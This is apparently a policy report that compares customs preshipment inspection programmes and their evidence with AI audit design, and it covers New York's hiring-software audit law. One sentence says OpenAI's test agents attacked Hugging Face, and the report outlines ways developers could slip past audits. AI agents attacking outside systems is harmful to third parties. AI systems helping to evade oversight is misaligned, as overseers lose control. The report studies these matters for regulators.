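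A more favourable explanation is that clearer rules and internal appeals resolved most disputes. Even in 1986, the companies accepted the original price in two-thirds of the cases they questioned. The panel may also have influenced companies that never appeared before it, since those that expected to lose had a reason to settle.

The move to customs contracts probably also mattered. When an inspection company raises the value for duty, the exporter still gets paid and has little to complain about. The importer has a grievance, but only exporters and inspection companies can use the panel. SGS's *Pre-shipment Inspection Internal Appeal Form* says that its category for price complaints does not cover customs valuation.

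Cost and the exclusion of importers seem the most convincing explanations for the low caseload, because both would limit the number of cases even if nobody feared retaliation. The fact that there were only two cases is therefore poor evidence that traders were satisfied. In June 2026, some WTO members asked for the Independent Entity to be modernised, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Customs Valuation Committee Discusses Preshipment Inspection Issues*.

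### Which AI audit questions have checkable answers?

A customs inspector compared a price with other prices, but an AI auditor often has no agreed reference for "safe enough". Two auditors could accept every test result and still disagree about whether a developer should release the model. Comparing the model with competitors' models would not resolve the disagreement, because a typical model could still be dangerous if the whole industry had weak safeguards. Bangladesh's inspectors could similarly make a false cardamom price look normal by certifying enough low prices.

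Many narrower questions do have a reference, as the table shows.

| Audit question | What the auditor can compare |
|---|---|
| Did the developer run the tests it promised before release? | Dated test records with the published safety framework |
| Are customers using the model that the testers examined? | The version in service with the version tested |
| Is a reported test result correct? | The result with a repeat using the same prompts and scoring |
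| Did the developer report a serious incident on time? | Incident records with the legal deadline |
| Is a public statement about a test true? | The statement with the internal results |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | No agreed reference |

The public most wants an answer to the last question. An auditor can still give a judgment on it, but should keep that judgment separate from the findings that others could check. A developer could then contest a faulty test without reopening the whole argument about risk.

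The auditor also needs a rule for cases where no comparison exists. SGS accepted the importer's figure, which was reasonable when the likely cost of a mistake was some lost duty. An AI auditor who did the same would approve the newest abilities most easily, because there would be no standard for them yet. It would be safer to report the question as unresolved and state what evidence would settle it.

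### The OpenAI dismissals

Access to the evidence can be as contentious as the findings. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

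The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. A researcher could have the job of talking to an evaluator and still share something that company policy did not allow. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what the researchers disclosed and what their instructions permitted. The published accounts do not settle either point, and OpenAI relies on its own investigation.

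American exporters had a similar problem in the 1980s, when there was no agreed rule on which business secrets an inspector could demand. An audit contract could reduce such disputes by listing what staff may show the auditor and naming someone outside the company to rule on doubtful cases. It could also protect employees who follow those rules. Without that protection, the auditor may lose its best sources even if the developer never formally refuses access.

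### Who would hear an appeal?

AI audits appear to have no equivalent of the Independent Entity, either for a developer that disputes a finding or for an auditor that cannot get the evidence it needs. The Illinois law gives the auditor a right to the necessary materials, but it sets up no panel to decide quickly what is necessary. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, and the developer and auditor can go to court over their contract, but both routes may take longer than the audit. In the European Union, the Court of Justice can review a fine that the Commission imposes on a model provider under the AI Act, but that is an appeal against a regulator's decision.

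In voluntary AI assessments, the developer and the assessor settle disagreements by negotiation, and the developer usually has the stronger position because it controls access. The assessor is more likely than the developer to keep quiet, for fear of losing future work, whereas in customs some exporters feared the inspection company.

An appeal panel for AI audits could copy the WTO's balanced membership and short deadlines for narrow questions, such as whether a developer must hand over a test log. It would need longer for disputed judgments about risk. To avoid ending up without cases, as the Independent Entity did, the panel should not require a large deposit from complainants. A regulator should also be able to bring a case, because an auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract may not dare to, and the people a dangerous model could harm are not parties to the audit.

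## Whether inspection raised revenue and reduced fraud

An inspection company could judge every price correctly without raising the government's revenue, because local customs officers still collected the duty. Economists have evaluated the programmes by studying how much duty governments collected and how well importers' declarations matched other records. On average, governments collected much more duty in the first years after hiring inspectors, and the gain exceeded the fees. But fraud apparently rose in some countries, and studies disagree about whether inspection helped or hindered trade.

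### Yang's comparison of 104 countries

Yang gathered yearly figures on import duties in 104 developing countries from 1980 to 2000. His estimate of the effect of inspection comes from the nineteen countries with figures from both before and after an inspection programme began. The others mainly show how duties changed elsewhere in the same years.

The countries that hired inspectors were poorer and more corrupt to begin with, so a simple comparison between users and non-users would have been misleading. Yang asked instead whether duties in a country rose above the path they had been following. In words, his basic equation is:

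log of duties = a × inspection + country effect + year effect + country trend + controls + error

"Inspection" is 1 if a programme ran for at least half the year and 0 otherwise. The country effect accounts for permanent differences between countries, and the year effect accounts for events that hit all of them at once, such as a world recession. The country trend accounts for steady growth or decline within each country. The coefficient *a* measures how far duties departed from the path these terms predict while a programme was running. Because the equation uses logarithms, a coefficient of 0.20 means a rise of about 22 percent.

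Yang's main estimate of the effect for the first five years of a programme was a coefficient of 0.20. Other versions of the equation gave coefficients between 0.14 and 0.28, and he summarises the effect as a rise of 15 to 30 percent.

Yang found practically no change in revenue from other taxes, which should also have risen if the government had become more honest or its economy was booming. This makes it less likely that the rise in duties came from other financial reforms, which a government that hires inspectors may also be making. Average tariff rates also did not change significantly. Duties had been flat for about nine years before the programmes started, so they were probably not just recovering from a bad year.

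Yang also compared only years in which the same people served as national leader, finance minister and head of customs. Indonesia alone had nine such periods between 1980 and 2000. The estimate for the first five years rose from 0.20 to 0.28, which makes it less likely that a change of government explains the result. But successful officials may stay in office longer, which would inflate this estimate. The checks could also miss a narrower reform, such as a new customs computer system that the same minister introduced in the same year as inspection.

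Yang's figures include some countries that later gave up inspection. After they did, their duties were, on average, about 1 percent higher than his equation would predict without inspection. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a lasting gain or loss of 25 percent, so it does not settle whether the benefits continued after the contracts ended.

### Where the extra duty came from

To see whether importers had become more honest, Yang divided a country's recorded imports by its trading partners' recorded exports to it and called the result the import capture ratio. Importers had no direct reason to lie in the exporting country, because customs services hardly ever shared these figures for enforcement.

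If a country's trading partners report exporting $100 million of goods to it and the country records $70 million of imports from them, the ratio of imports to exports is 0.70. A low ratio suggests that importers or customs officers are understating values. Freight costs raise the ratio, because import figures usually include them and export figures do not. Freight costs and recording errors would distort a comparison over time only if they changed when inspection began.

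The ratio rose by about 7 percent in the first five years of a programme. In the example, recorded imports would rise from $70 million to about $75 million. The gain disappeared after the fifth year. Importers may have found other ways to cheat by then. But this part of the study covers only 39 countries, and Yang observed just nine of them both before and after adoption.

Yang also looked for false tariff classification. If importers pass televisions off as machine parts, recorded imports of televisions fall short of trading partners' exports, while recorded imports of machine parts exceed them. False classification therefore makes capture ratios more uneven across products. Yang compared 82 product groups and found that the ratios became more even in the first five years, which suggests less misclassification. The estimate for later years was similar but less certain.

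The 7 percent gain seems too small to account for all the extra revenue. In the same 39 countries, duties rose by about 26 percent in the first five years. If importers had raised all their declared values by 7 percent, duties would have risen by only 7 percent. More accurate tariff classes probably explain part of the difference. Importers may also have corrected their values most on heavily taxed goods, where they had the most to gain from cheating. But some of the increase could have come from changes unrelated to inspection.

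The effect on duties looked even larger after the fifth year, when the estimate reached 0.43, or about 54 percent. Yang regards this later effect as speculative, although it is plausible that the effect would grow as ministries trained staff and learned to use the reports, and as inspection companies learned the prices of a country's imports. Duties levelled off between the third and seventh years and jumped in the eighth, at about the time when other taxes also rose, so a wider reform may have been responsible. When Yang compared only years with the same leaders, the later estimate fell from 0.43 to 0.32. He also found statistically significant declines in falsified declarations only in the early years.

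### Did inspection pay for itself?

Yang compared the extra duty in the first five years with the companies' fees. He set a country's annual imports at 100 and used 0.14, the lowest of his estimates, for the effect on duties:

15.25 × e^0.14 = 17.54

| Item | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Imports | 100 |
| Fees, at 1 percent of the 90 percent inspected | 0.90 |
| Duties before inspection | 15.25 |
| Duties during the first five years | 17.54 |
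| Extra duty | 2.29 |

The government therefore collected about 2.55 units of extra duty for each unit it paid in fees. A rise in duties of only 6 percent would have covered the fees. But the 95 percent range for Yang's estimate is wide, from a rise of about 1 percent to about 32 percent, which would put the ratio of extra duty to fees anywhere between 0.2 and 5.4.

The calculation leaves out the cost to traders. Hamilton and colleagues had estimated that inspection cost American exporters about 1.3 percent of the value of their shipments in the 1980s. If the same figure held for all inspected imports, it would add 1.17 to the cost, bringing the total to 2.07, only slightly less than the extra duty of 2.29.

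The ratio also doesn't measure how much richer the country became, because most of the extra duty was money that importers or corrupt officers would otherwise have kept. A finance minister could reasonably consider the programme a success even though the economy as a whole gained much less than the treasury did.

### How inspection could increase fraud

In *Tariff evasion and customs corruption*, Cadot, Ansón and Olarreaga (2003) modelled inspection under a corrupt customs service and showed that it could either reduce or increase fraud. Their model includes the information that the inspection company produces and the incentives for importers and customs officers to collude.

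Jean and Mitaritonna (2010) note in *Determinants and Pervasiveness of the Evasion* that customs officers are more likely to discover a large understatement than a small one, so large understatements more often give them the chance to take a bribe instead of imposing a fine.

How an inspection report changes this bargain depends on who uses it. If the officer's superiors compare the report with the duty paid, both the officer and the importer run a greater risk of punishment, and fraud should fall. If only the officer uses the report, he or she can work out from it how much the importer is saving and how large a bribe to demand, and the treasury may gain nothing. Officers may also stop checking goods themselves because they expect the inspection company to do it.

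A hypothetical example shows how this last response could increase fraud. Suppose customs officers catch 40 of every 100 false invoices and 60 get through. The government then hires an inspection company that catches 50. If the officers still catch 40 percent of the rest, only 30 get through, but if they stop looking, 50 get through. If the officers stop looking and the company is careless and catches only 20, 80 get through, each with a report that makes its false price look genuine. Importers who notice this will submit more false invoices.

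The inspection company and the customs service therefore need reasons to watch each other. *Mutual supervision in preshipment inspection programs* (Dequiedt, Geourjon and Rota-Graziosi, 2012) uses a model to find the best design for such a programme. In that model, the government relies on mutual supervision to give both the right incentives.

Corrupt officials can also adapt to outsiders. *Corruption in Customs* describes a new form of manipulation at Madagascar's main port after a third party took over assigning inspectors.

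### Argentina, Indonesia and the Philippines

Cadot and colleagues also examined actual programmes in three countries and concluded that inspection had reduced fraud in the Philippines, increased it in Argentina and had no significant effect in Indonesia. The abstract of the journal version, Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga's *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* (2006), also reports a decrease in the Philippines and an increase in Argentina, but it reports an increase in Indonesia too.

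The abstracts do not explain the change. The first refers to fraud and the second to underinvoicing, so the economists may have narrowed what they were measuring. The Indonesian estimate may also have been positive from the start but too uncertain to count as significant, and a small change in data or method could then have made it significant. A later review by the economist Cyril Chalendard adds to the confusion over the final result by citing the 2006 article for the finding that inspection had no impact in Indonesia. The Indonesian result is therefore too uncertain to rely on.

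The findings for Argentina and the Philippines appear in both abstracts. Another objection to the Philippine finding is that importers may have merely moved their evasion into uninspected channels, a possibility Yang could not rule out in a separate study of that country.

These results are compatible with Yang's worldwide average. All three countries are among his nineteen, and inspection could have raised revenue in most of the group while backfiring in Argentina. Duty collections can also rise while underinvoicing gets worse, if importers stop declaring false tariff classes or import more goods. Traders in Indonesia also benefited from faster clearance, as Yang cites survey evidence that goods cleared customs much more quickly under inspection.

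When results vary this much, the average is a poor guide for a government deciding whether to hire inspectors. According to Chalendard's review, Jean and Mitaritonna found that inspection seemed to work less well in the least developed countries. This is discouraging because poorer countries were more likely to adopt it.

### Inspection within one African country

Chalendard (2015), in *Use of Internal Information, External Information Acquisition and Customs Underreporting*, studied the 2013 customs records of a country in sub-Saharan Africa whose name he had to keep confidential. The country employed an inspection company, which checked some kinds of goods more often than others. If inspection discouraged fraud, the goods the company checked more often should have had more accurate declarations.

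Chalendard divided trade into 8,749 combinations of product and trading partner, such as a type of shoe from China. For each combination, he calculated a trade gap, which is the log of the partner's recorded exports minus the log of the country's recorded imports. A larger gap suggests more underreporting. On average, the company had inspected about 64 percent of the shipments in each combination.

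Comparing these gaps with inspection rates might understate the benefits of inspection. The company was supposed to concentrate on risky goods, so frequent inspection and frequent fraud would tend to occur together even if inspection worked. Chalendard therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how often goods are inspected but has no other connection with fraud. His variable was the share of declarations that went through the country's main customs office. Customs assigned shipments to offices by features such as the type of goods and container size, and some of these features also made inspection more likely.

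With this method, each additional percentage point of inspection reduced measured underreporting by about 0.7 percent, compared with 0.36 percent in the plain comparison. Inspection also narrowed the gap between the weights the two countries recorded, which is useful evidence because freight costs do not affect weight.

The method works only if the main office affected the trade gap solely through inspection. Chalendard argues that the offices enforced the rules about equally well, and he allows for differences in tax rates, trading partners and broad product groups. He also reports that the main office's share of declarations does not by itself predict the trade gap. This last result is weak support, because if the share predicts inspection and inspection reduces the gap, then the share should predict the gap too.

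Chalendard's estimate is hard to believe when extrapolated far. It implies that going from no inspection to full inspection would double recorded imports relative to partners' exports, whereas Yang found an improvement of 7 percent. This may be partly because Chalendard counts small and large trade flows equally, while Yang uses national totals. Chalendard's study is better evidence that inspection helped in this country than of how much it helped.

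He also found that the trade gap was smaller for products with many previous import declarations. Having 1 percent more declarations was associated with about 0.4 percent less underreporting. He thinks customs officers had learned what these goods normally cost. If so, customs could do some of the inspection company's work at little cost by making better use of old records. But the cause could run the other way, because goods that importers smuggle or mislabel leave fewer declarations.

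Chalendard did not compare the benefits of inspection with the fees, and he says his results alone do not justify hiring an inspection company. He suggests that customs services exchange information directly, which could give an importing country a second record of each shipment without a private inspector.

### Did inspection help or hinder trade?

Inspection could discourage trade by adding costs and delays, or encourage it by getting honest importers through customs faster. In the World Bank study *Do private inspection programs affect trade facilitation?*, Velea, Wilson and Cadot (2010) found that inspection raised import volumes by about 2 to 10 percent. They suggest that the benefit came from faster and more reliable clearance rather than better tax collection. They also state that earlier research had found little effect on revenue or corruption, which is hard to reconcile with the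 large revenue gains Yang had reported two years earlier.

Beverelli, Braml and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous Trade Effects of Pre-Shipment Inspections*, found the opposite effect on trade. They examined 32 countries that required inspections between 2010 and 2018 and followed each product as governments introduced or removed the requirement. On average, the requirement reduced a country's imports of the product from each trading partner by 4.9 percent. The estimate remained negative when they used an instrumental variable and when they compared products about equally likely to need inspection.

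Food was an exception. Inspection raised food imports by 13.8 percent, and imports more than doubled for goods that also needed documents showing they met health rules. Beverelli and colleagues attribute this to the information an inspection gives buyers, who cannot easily tell whether food is safe when it arrives and so may value an inspector's assurance more than the inspection costs. For many manufactured goods, the assurance is worth less than the cost.

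The two studies disagree about the average effect on trade, but they may cover different kinds of inspection. Most governments gave up customs inspection during the years that Beverelli and colleagues studied. The value of imports subject to inspection fell from $700 billion in 2010 to $87 billion in 2018. Some of the remaining requirements concerned product safety more than duty.

Beverelli and colleagues mostly use the values that importing countries record. If inspection makes importers declare higher, more accurate values, recorded imports rise even when the same goods arrive. Yang avoids this problem by using the exporting countries' records. He finds no significant change in imports during the first five years of inspection and an increase of about 13 percent afterwards, but he considers the later result speculative.

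The evidence that inspection raised revenue is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased trade, and the early revenue gains are more certain than the later ones.

### What could a study of AI audits count?

Yang could measure the success of customs inspection by revenue because client governments wanted more duty and recorded how much they collected. AI audits have no comparable measure. They are meant to prevent serious harm, and the worst harms should be too rare for a count of them to show whether audits work.

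Suppose each of ten developers has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and audits reduce it to 0.5 percent. The chance that none of them causes one in ten years would be about 37 percent without audits and 61 percent with them, so a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the audits had worked.

The audits could still be worth their cost. A $1 million audit pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by a tenth of a percentage point. But nobody could detect such a small change by counting disasters. A study would need to measure more frequent events, and each obvious candidate has a weakness.

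| Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents reported | Audits may lead developers to report more incidents even as fewer occur |
| Faults fixed after an outside finding | The developer might have found them anyway |
| Safety promises kept | A developer can promise less |
| Success rate of a standard set of attacks | A developer can prepare for those attacks and neglect others |
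| Difference between a developer's test result and an outsider's repeat | It covers only questions that somebody can test |

The difference between test results is the closest equivalent to the import capture ratio. Both compare two records of the same thing, only one of which comes from a party with much reason to falsify it.

Brundage and colleagues reported that developers fixed safety problems that government testers had found, which is some evidence that outside testing changes what developers do. To judge how much difference the testers made, we would need to know how many of these problems the developers would have fixed without them. The Gujarat experiment could measure the effect of better audits on pollution because half the plants stayed under the old rules. Developers do not pay the government testers, so the result might not hold for auditors that developers hire.

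Yang's method would be difficult to apply to AI developers. He compared nineteen countries that adopted inspection at different times with many others. The Illinois audit requirement will apply to only a few developers, and it takes effect for all of them in January 2028. If their safety records improve that year, better technology or pressure from customers might be the reason. Developers that bring in auditors voluntarily before then may also be improving their safety in other ways, just as a finance minister who hires inspectors may be making other reforms.

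Yang's comparison with other taxes suggests a partial way to check whether an AI audit caused an improvement. Researchers could track something that the audit does not cover but that a general improvement would affect. For example, an audit might examine how well a developer protects its model weights but not how well it protects its customers' personal data. If both kinds of protection improved equally, the audit probably was not the main cause.

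A regulator could also run an experiment within each developer, since developers carry out many tests. It would choose half of the tests at random and tell the developer in advance that an outsider will repeat them. The outsider would then repeat some tests from both halves. If the developer's results were more accurate in the half it expected to be checked, the prospect of an audit had improved them. The experiment would measure the accuracy of reports rather than the safety of models. It should run for several years, because an early gain might fade, as the improvement in the import capture ratio did.

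## How importers avoided inspection

Most programmes exempted small consignments and certain kinds of goods from inspection, so an importer could try to evade duty by making a shipment fit an exemption. When people switch from a monitored way of breaking a rule to an unmonitored one, economists call it displacement. The clearest evidence of displacement in customs comes from the Philippines, where the government narrowed one exemption in 1990 and left another open.

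### Small shipments in the Philippines

At the end of 1989, the Philippines required inspection of goods from only nine places of origin: Brunei, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. Shipments from these places were exempt if the importer declared a value below $5,000. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) describes two ways to exploit this exemption. Importers usually split a large order into batches that could each be declared below the limit. They could also understate the value of a single shipment worth slightly more than $5,000.

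The government cut the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November, without warning either time. Each time, importers shifted goods into shipments below the new limit. After May, fewer goods from the nine places arrived in shipments declared at $2,500 to $5,000, and more arrived in shipments declared at $500 to $2,500. After November, fewer arrived in the $500 to $2,500 range too. Goods from the rest of the world, which needed no inspection at the time, showed no such shifts.

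Importers could still avoid inspection through the Philippines' export processing zones, where licensed factories could import materials duty-free. The government exempted the zones' imports from inspection to encourage investment. An importer who had a business in a zone, or an arrangement with someone else's, could bring goods in duty-free and divert them to the domestic market. Local informants told Yang that this happened.

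Yang used customs records of individual shipments to compare the six months before the first cut with the fifteen months from December 1990. Goods from other origins served as the comparison group, because a new penalty for smuggling or a pay rise for customs officers should have affected all origins alike. The table shows how much more each share of imports changed for the nine places than for other origins.

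| Type of shipment | Relative change in share of imports |
|---|---|
| Declared at $500 to $5,000 | −1.7 percentage points |
| Declared below $500 | Almost none |
| Sent to an export processing zone | +2.7 percentage points |
| All three together | +1.0 percentage point |

The 1.0-point rise in the last row is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the stricter limit may have left total duty avoidance unchanged. But the 95 percent range runs from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.5, and a fall of 1.5 points would have been nearly as large as the drop in small shipments.

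The evidence for the rise in zone shipments is stronger. The two groups of origins had shown no diverging trends in the previous eighteen months. Yang also found no large change in how much the Philippines imported from each origin, so importers do not seem to have rerouted goods through uninspected countries. Some of the shift may have been legal, because a factory that had been evading duty on its materials could move into a zone and become exempt, although the treasury lost the duty either way.

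Oddly, zone shipments rose by more than small shipments fell. The difference may be due to chance, or importers who had gone to the trouble of setting up in a zone may then have used it for goods on which they had previously paid duty. Factories in the zones may also have bought more from Asia for ordinary business reasons, in which case Yang's estimate overstates displacement. But he could not observe goods that bypassed customs altogether, so he may have missed some displacement.

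### Why importers with more at stake switched

Yang explains the shift with a simple model. Let T be the duty an importer would owe if it were honest, and s the share of its goods that it smuggles. By smuggling, it saves Ts in duty. It also faces costs that rise with the square of s, because smuggling on a large scale is harder to hide. The number g measures how steeply those costs rise. Finally, there may be a fixed cost F, such as the expense of setting up a front company. The importer's gain is:

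gain = Ts − gs² − F

The gain is largest when s = T/2g. Suppose an importer owes 100 in duty and can either split its shipments or use an export processing zone.

| Method | g | F | Best share to smuggle | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting shipments, old limit | 100 | 0 | One half | 25 |
| Export processing zone | 100 | 10 | One half | 15 |
| Splitting shipments, new limit | 250 | 0 | One fifth | 10 |

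Under the old limit, the importer splits its shipments because it gains 25 that way and would gain only 15 by using the zone. The new limit makes splitting more expensive and raises g to 250. Without the zone, the importer would cut its smuggling from half of its goods to one fifth, and the treasury's loss would fall from 50 to 20. But the zone now offers the larger gain, so the importer switches to it and still smuggles half of its goods. The treasury still loses 50. The importer is 10 worse off, only because it spent that amount to enter the zone.

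Stricter enforcement could even increase smuggling. If the zone had a fixed cost of 20 and a g of only 80, the importer would still prefer to split shipments under the old limit. Under the new limit, it would move to the zone and smuggle 62.5 percent of its goods. Yang thinks the real zones were somewhat like this, expensive to enter but cheap to smuggle through, because customs officers had little reason to look closely at duty-free goods.

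A smaller importer that owes only 60 in duty would gain 9 from the zone in the table but pay 10 to enter it, so it keeps splitting its shipments and reduces its smuggling from 30 percent to 12 percent. With these figures, switching to the zone pays only for importers that owe more than about 82. Importers owe more duty when tariffs or import volumes are higher, so Yang expected more displacement in those cases.

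The shipment records broadly fit this prediction. For paper products, which had a fairly typical import volume, a tariff 10 percentage points higher was associated with 1.6 points more displacement to the zones. Importers were therefore unlikely to be trying only to avoid inspection delays, because a delay is no worse for high-tariff goods. The pattern also makes it less likely that the zones were merely growing for other reasons.

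Yang had no figures for individual importers, so he used the import volume of each product group. He found, as the model predicts, that tariffs mattered less where volumes were high. But his coefficients imply that above roughly $40 million of imports a month, higher tariffs were associated with less displacement, which the model does not predict. Machinery, the largest group, was far above that level. The results are therefore better evidence that importers wanted to avoid duty than that they weighed fixed and variable costs as the model assumes.

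### The bill for the lower limit

Yang estimates that the lower limit cost the Philippine government a net $36.8 million over fifteen months. The government gained about $24.6 million, most of it duty on goods that importers could no longer pass off as small shipments. But it lost an estimated $33.3 million in duty on goods that moved to the zones, and it paid $28.0 million for nearly 125,000 extra inspections.

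The inspections would have lost money even if nobody had moved to the zones, since the fees exceeded the extra duty by about $6 million. Each inspection cost at least $225, which at the average tariff of 17.8 percent was more than the entire duty on any shipment worth less than about $1,260. The government had good reason to exempt small shipments, even though the exemption encouraged importers to make large ones look small. It might have done better to inspect a random sample. Checking one in twenty of the newly covered shipments would have cost $1.4 million and still made splitting large shipments riskier.

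Defenders of preshipment inspection can reply that the exemptions were narrow. Where figures exist, programmes usually covered 80 to 90 percent of imports, and governments could extend that coverage, as the Philippines did in March 1992 when it began to require inspection of goods from every country. The large average rise in duties across countries also suggests that displacement did not usually cancel the benefits.

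High coverage is evidence against the claim that inspection was useless, but it measures how much trade was inspected, not how much fraud. Dishonest importers have the most reason to seek out the uninspected 10 or 20 percent. In the Philippines, goods worth less than 3 percent of imports from the nine places were enough to turn a small loss into a large one. The 1992 extension stopped importers from escaping inspection by buying from an uncovered country, but Yang does not report that the government ended the exemption for the zones.

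### New York's audits of hiring software

In the Philippines, the government decided which shipments needed inspection, so importers could avoid inspection only by changing the shipment or its papers. New York City's AI audit law, Local Law 144, lets the companies it regulates decide more. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain hiring software to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and tell applicants that they use the software.

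The audit compares how often the software favours people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city law sets no minimum.

An employer needs an audit only if the software replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two employers could therefore use the same program, but only one would need an audit because the other gives more weight to interviews. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

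*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports a test of compliance with the law in which 155 students looked for audits as a job seeker might. In the autumn of 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers, then counted 18 with an audit report and 13 with a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

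A later search found little more. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, but these included audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An earlier industry report found that more than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies used software to track applicants, although not all such software needs an audit.

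These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use the software, might use it in a way the law does not cover, or might be hiding it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Their sample was also mostly employers that had hired Cornell graduates. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

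One employer said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, to comply with the city's law. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether. Both responses are legal, and some supporters of the law might welcome them. But applicants in other cities gain nothing if an employer keeps using an unaudited tool there.

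Some employers may also have commissioned audits and suppressed the results. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, audit providers said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report that showed low ratios for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the software in the city.

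An employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it. The law's fines range from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination case based on the published figures could cost much more.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and judged the system ineffective. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. The complaint system was partly to blame, since 75 percent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased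 risk for employers* (2026).

The department had also looked at the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these companies came from lists of employers with published audits, so reviewing them could not show how many employers had wrongly decided that they did not need an audit.

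The department had some excuse. In written testimony to the city council in June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, said the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of published audits. But it declined to look for violations beyond those people complained about, or to find out why so few people complained.

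That refusal leaves the largest gap open. Applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gives to a score, so they have little basis for a complaint. The department could instead choose a few dozen large employers that have published nothing and ask them how they use hiring software. Wright and colleagues thought the department had no legal power to start such investigations, but the Comptroller's review concluded that it did.

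Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff, and that algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. A wider legal definition would also help. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, covers hiring tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). An employer could not avoid the law merely by giving something else slightly more weight. But the law requires notices to applicants, not bias audits.

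### What an AI developer could keep out of an audit

An audit that covers only public releases would leave a developer free to use an unaudited model internally. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use too, since harm can start inside a developer, as it did when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer would probably delay an audit rather than avoid it permanently, because it would lose sales by never releasing the model. It could use the model for its own research for several months and submit it for audit only when ready to sell it.

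Developers may respond differently to size limits, such as the revenue and computing thresholds in Illinois. A developer there cannot get under the revenue threshold by dividing itself into smaller companies, the way importers divided their shipments, because its affiliates' revenue counts. A leading developer could keep its training runs just below the computing limit, but selling a weaker model would probably cost it far more than a $1 million audit. The limit is more likely to influence a smaller company that is about to cross it, which might stop a training run just short of the limit, much as importers declared shipments just under $5,000.

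Brundage and colleagues propose a new review after major changes, such as a release or a serious incident. If only major changes triggered a review, a developer could also avoid one by splitting an improvement into a series of minor updates. They would combine these reviews with continuous automated monitoring, which would make splitting less useful. They also want each audit report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, so that readers know when a change has made it out of date.

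These gaps would permit displacement, but nobody has shown that AI developers have moved work to avoid an audit. To detect a shift, a regulator would need records from before the Illinois audits begin, just as Yang had records from before the Philippines lowered its limit. The regulator could record how long developers use models internally before releasing them, then compare developers that need an audit with those below the limits. If internal use lengthened only among the audited developers, displacement would be a likely explanation, although the largest companies might also delay releases for other reasons.

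A regulator could learn more about exemption claims by requiring companies to explain them in writing and checking a random sample. New York's department cannot easily do this because it has no list of employers that use hiring software. Few companies can afford to train the largest AI models, so a list of those near the limits would be short, and a regulator could ask each one how much computing it had used.

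## What client governments did with the reports

Inspection reports could bring in duty only if the client government used them, and many governments made little use of them. The World Bank's 2001 note on inspection cites case studies in which customs administrations often disregarded the companies' findings. It also cites reports of revenue shortfalls of up to 50 percent in some countries.

### How an accurate report could change nothing

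The importer in the earlier example saves $8,000 in duty by declaring $100,000 worth of machine parts at $60,000. The inspection company puts the true value on its report, but a corrupt customs officer accepts the invoice anyway. Nobody notices the missing $8,000 unless a superior compares the report with the receipt.

Honest officers could not always use the reports either. According to Mikuriya, when Kenya still hired inspectors only to protect its foreign currency, about half of their reports had not arrived when the goods did. Kenya later introduced electronic reports to fix this.

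In some countries, the officials whom the reports might expose were involved in the contract. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the customs service signed the agreement with the inspection company. Dequiedt and colleagues object to this and want a body above customs, usually the finance ministry, to run the tender and manage the contract. They concede that if the top of the government is corrupt too, there is no point in hiring inspectors to improve it.

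An accurate price also did not prevent bribes unrelated to the price. An officer can demand money to release goods quickly even if the importer's papers are perfect. In 2000, as the Philippines ended thirteen years of inspection, the US Trade Representative was still hearing periodic reports of such demands there.

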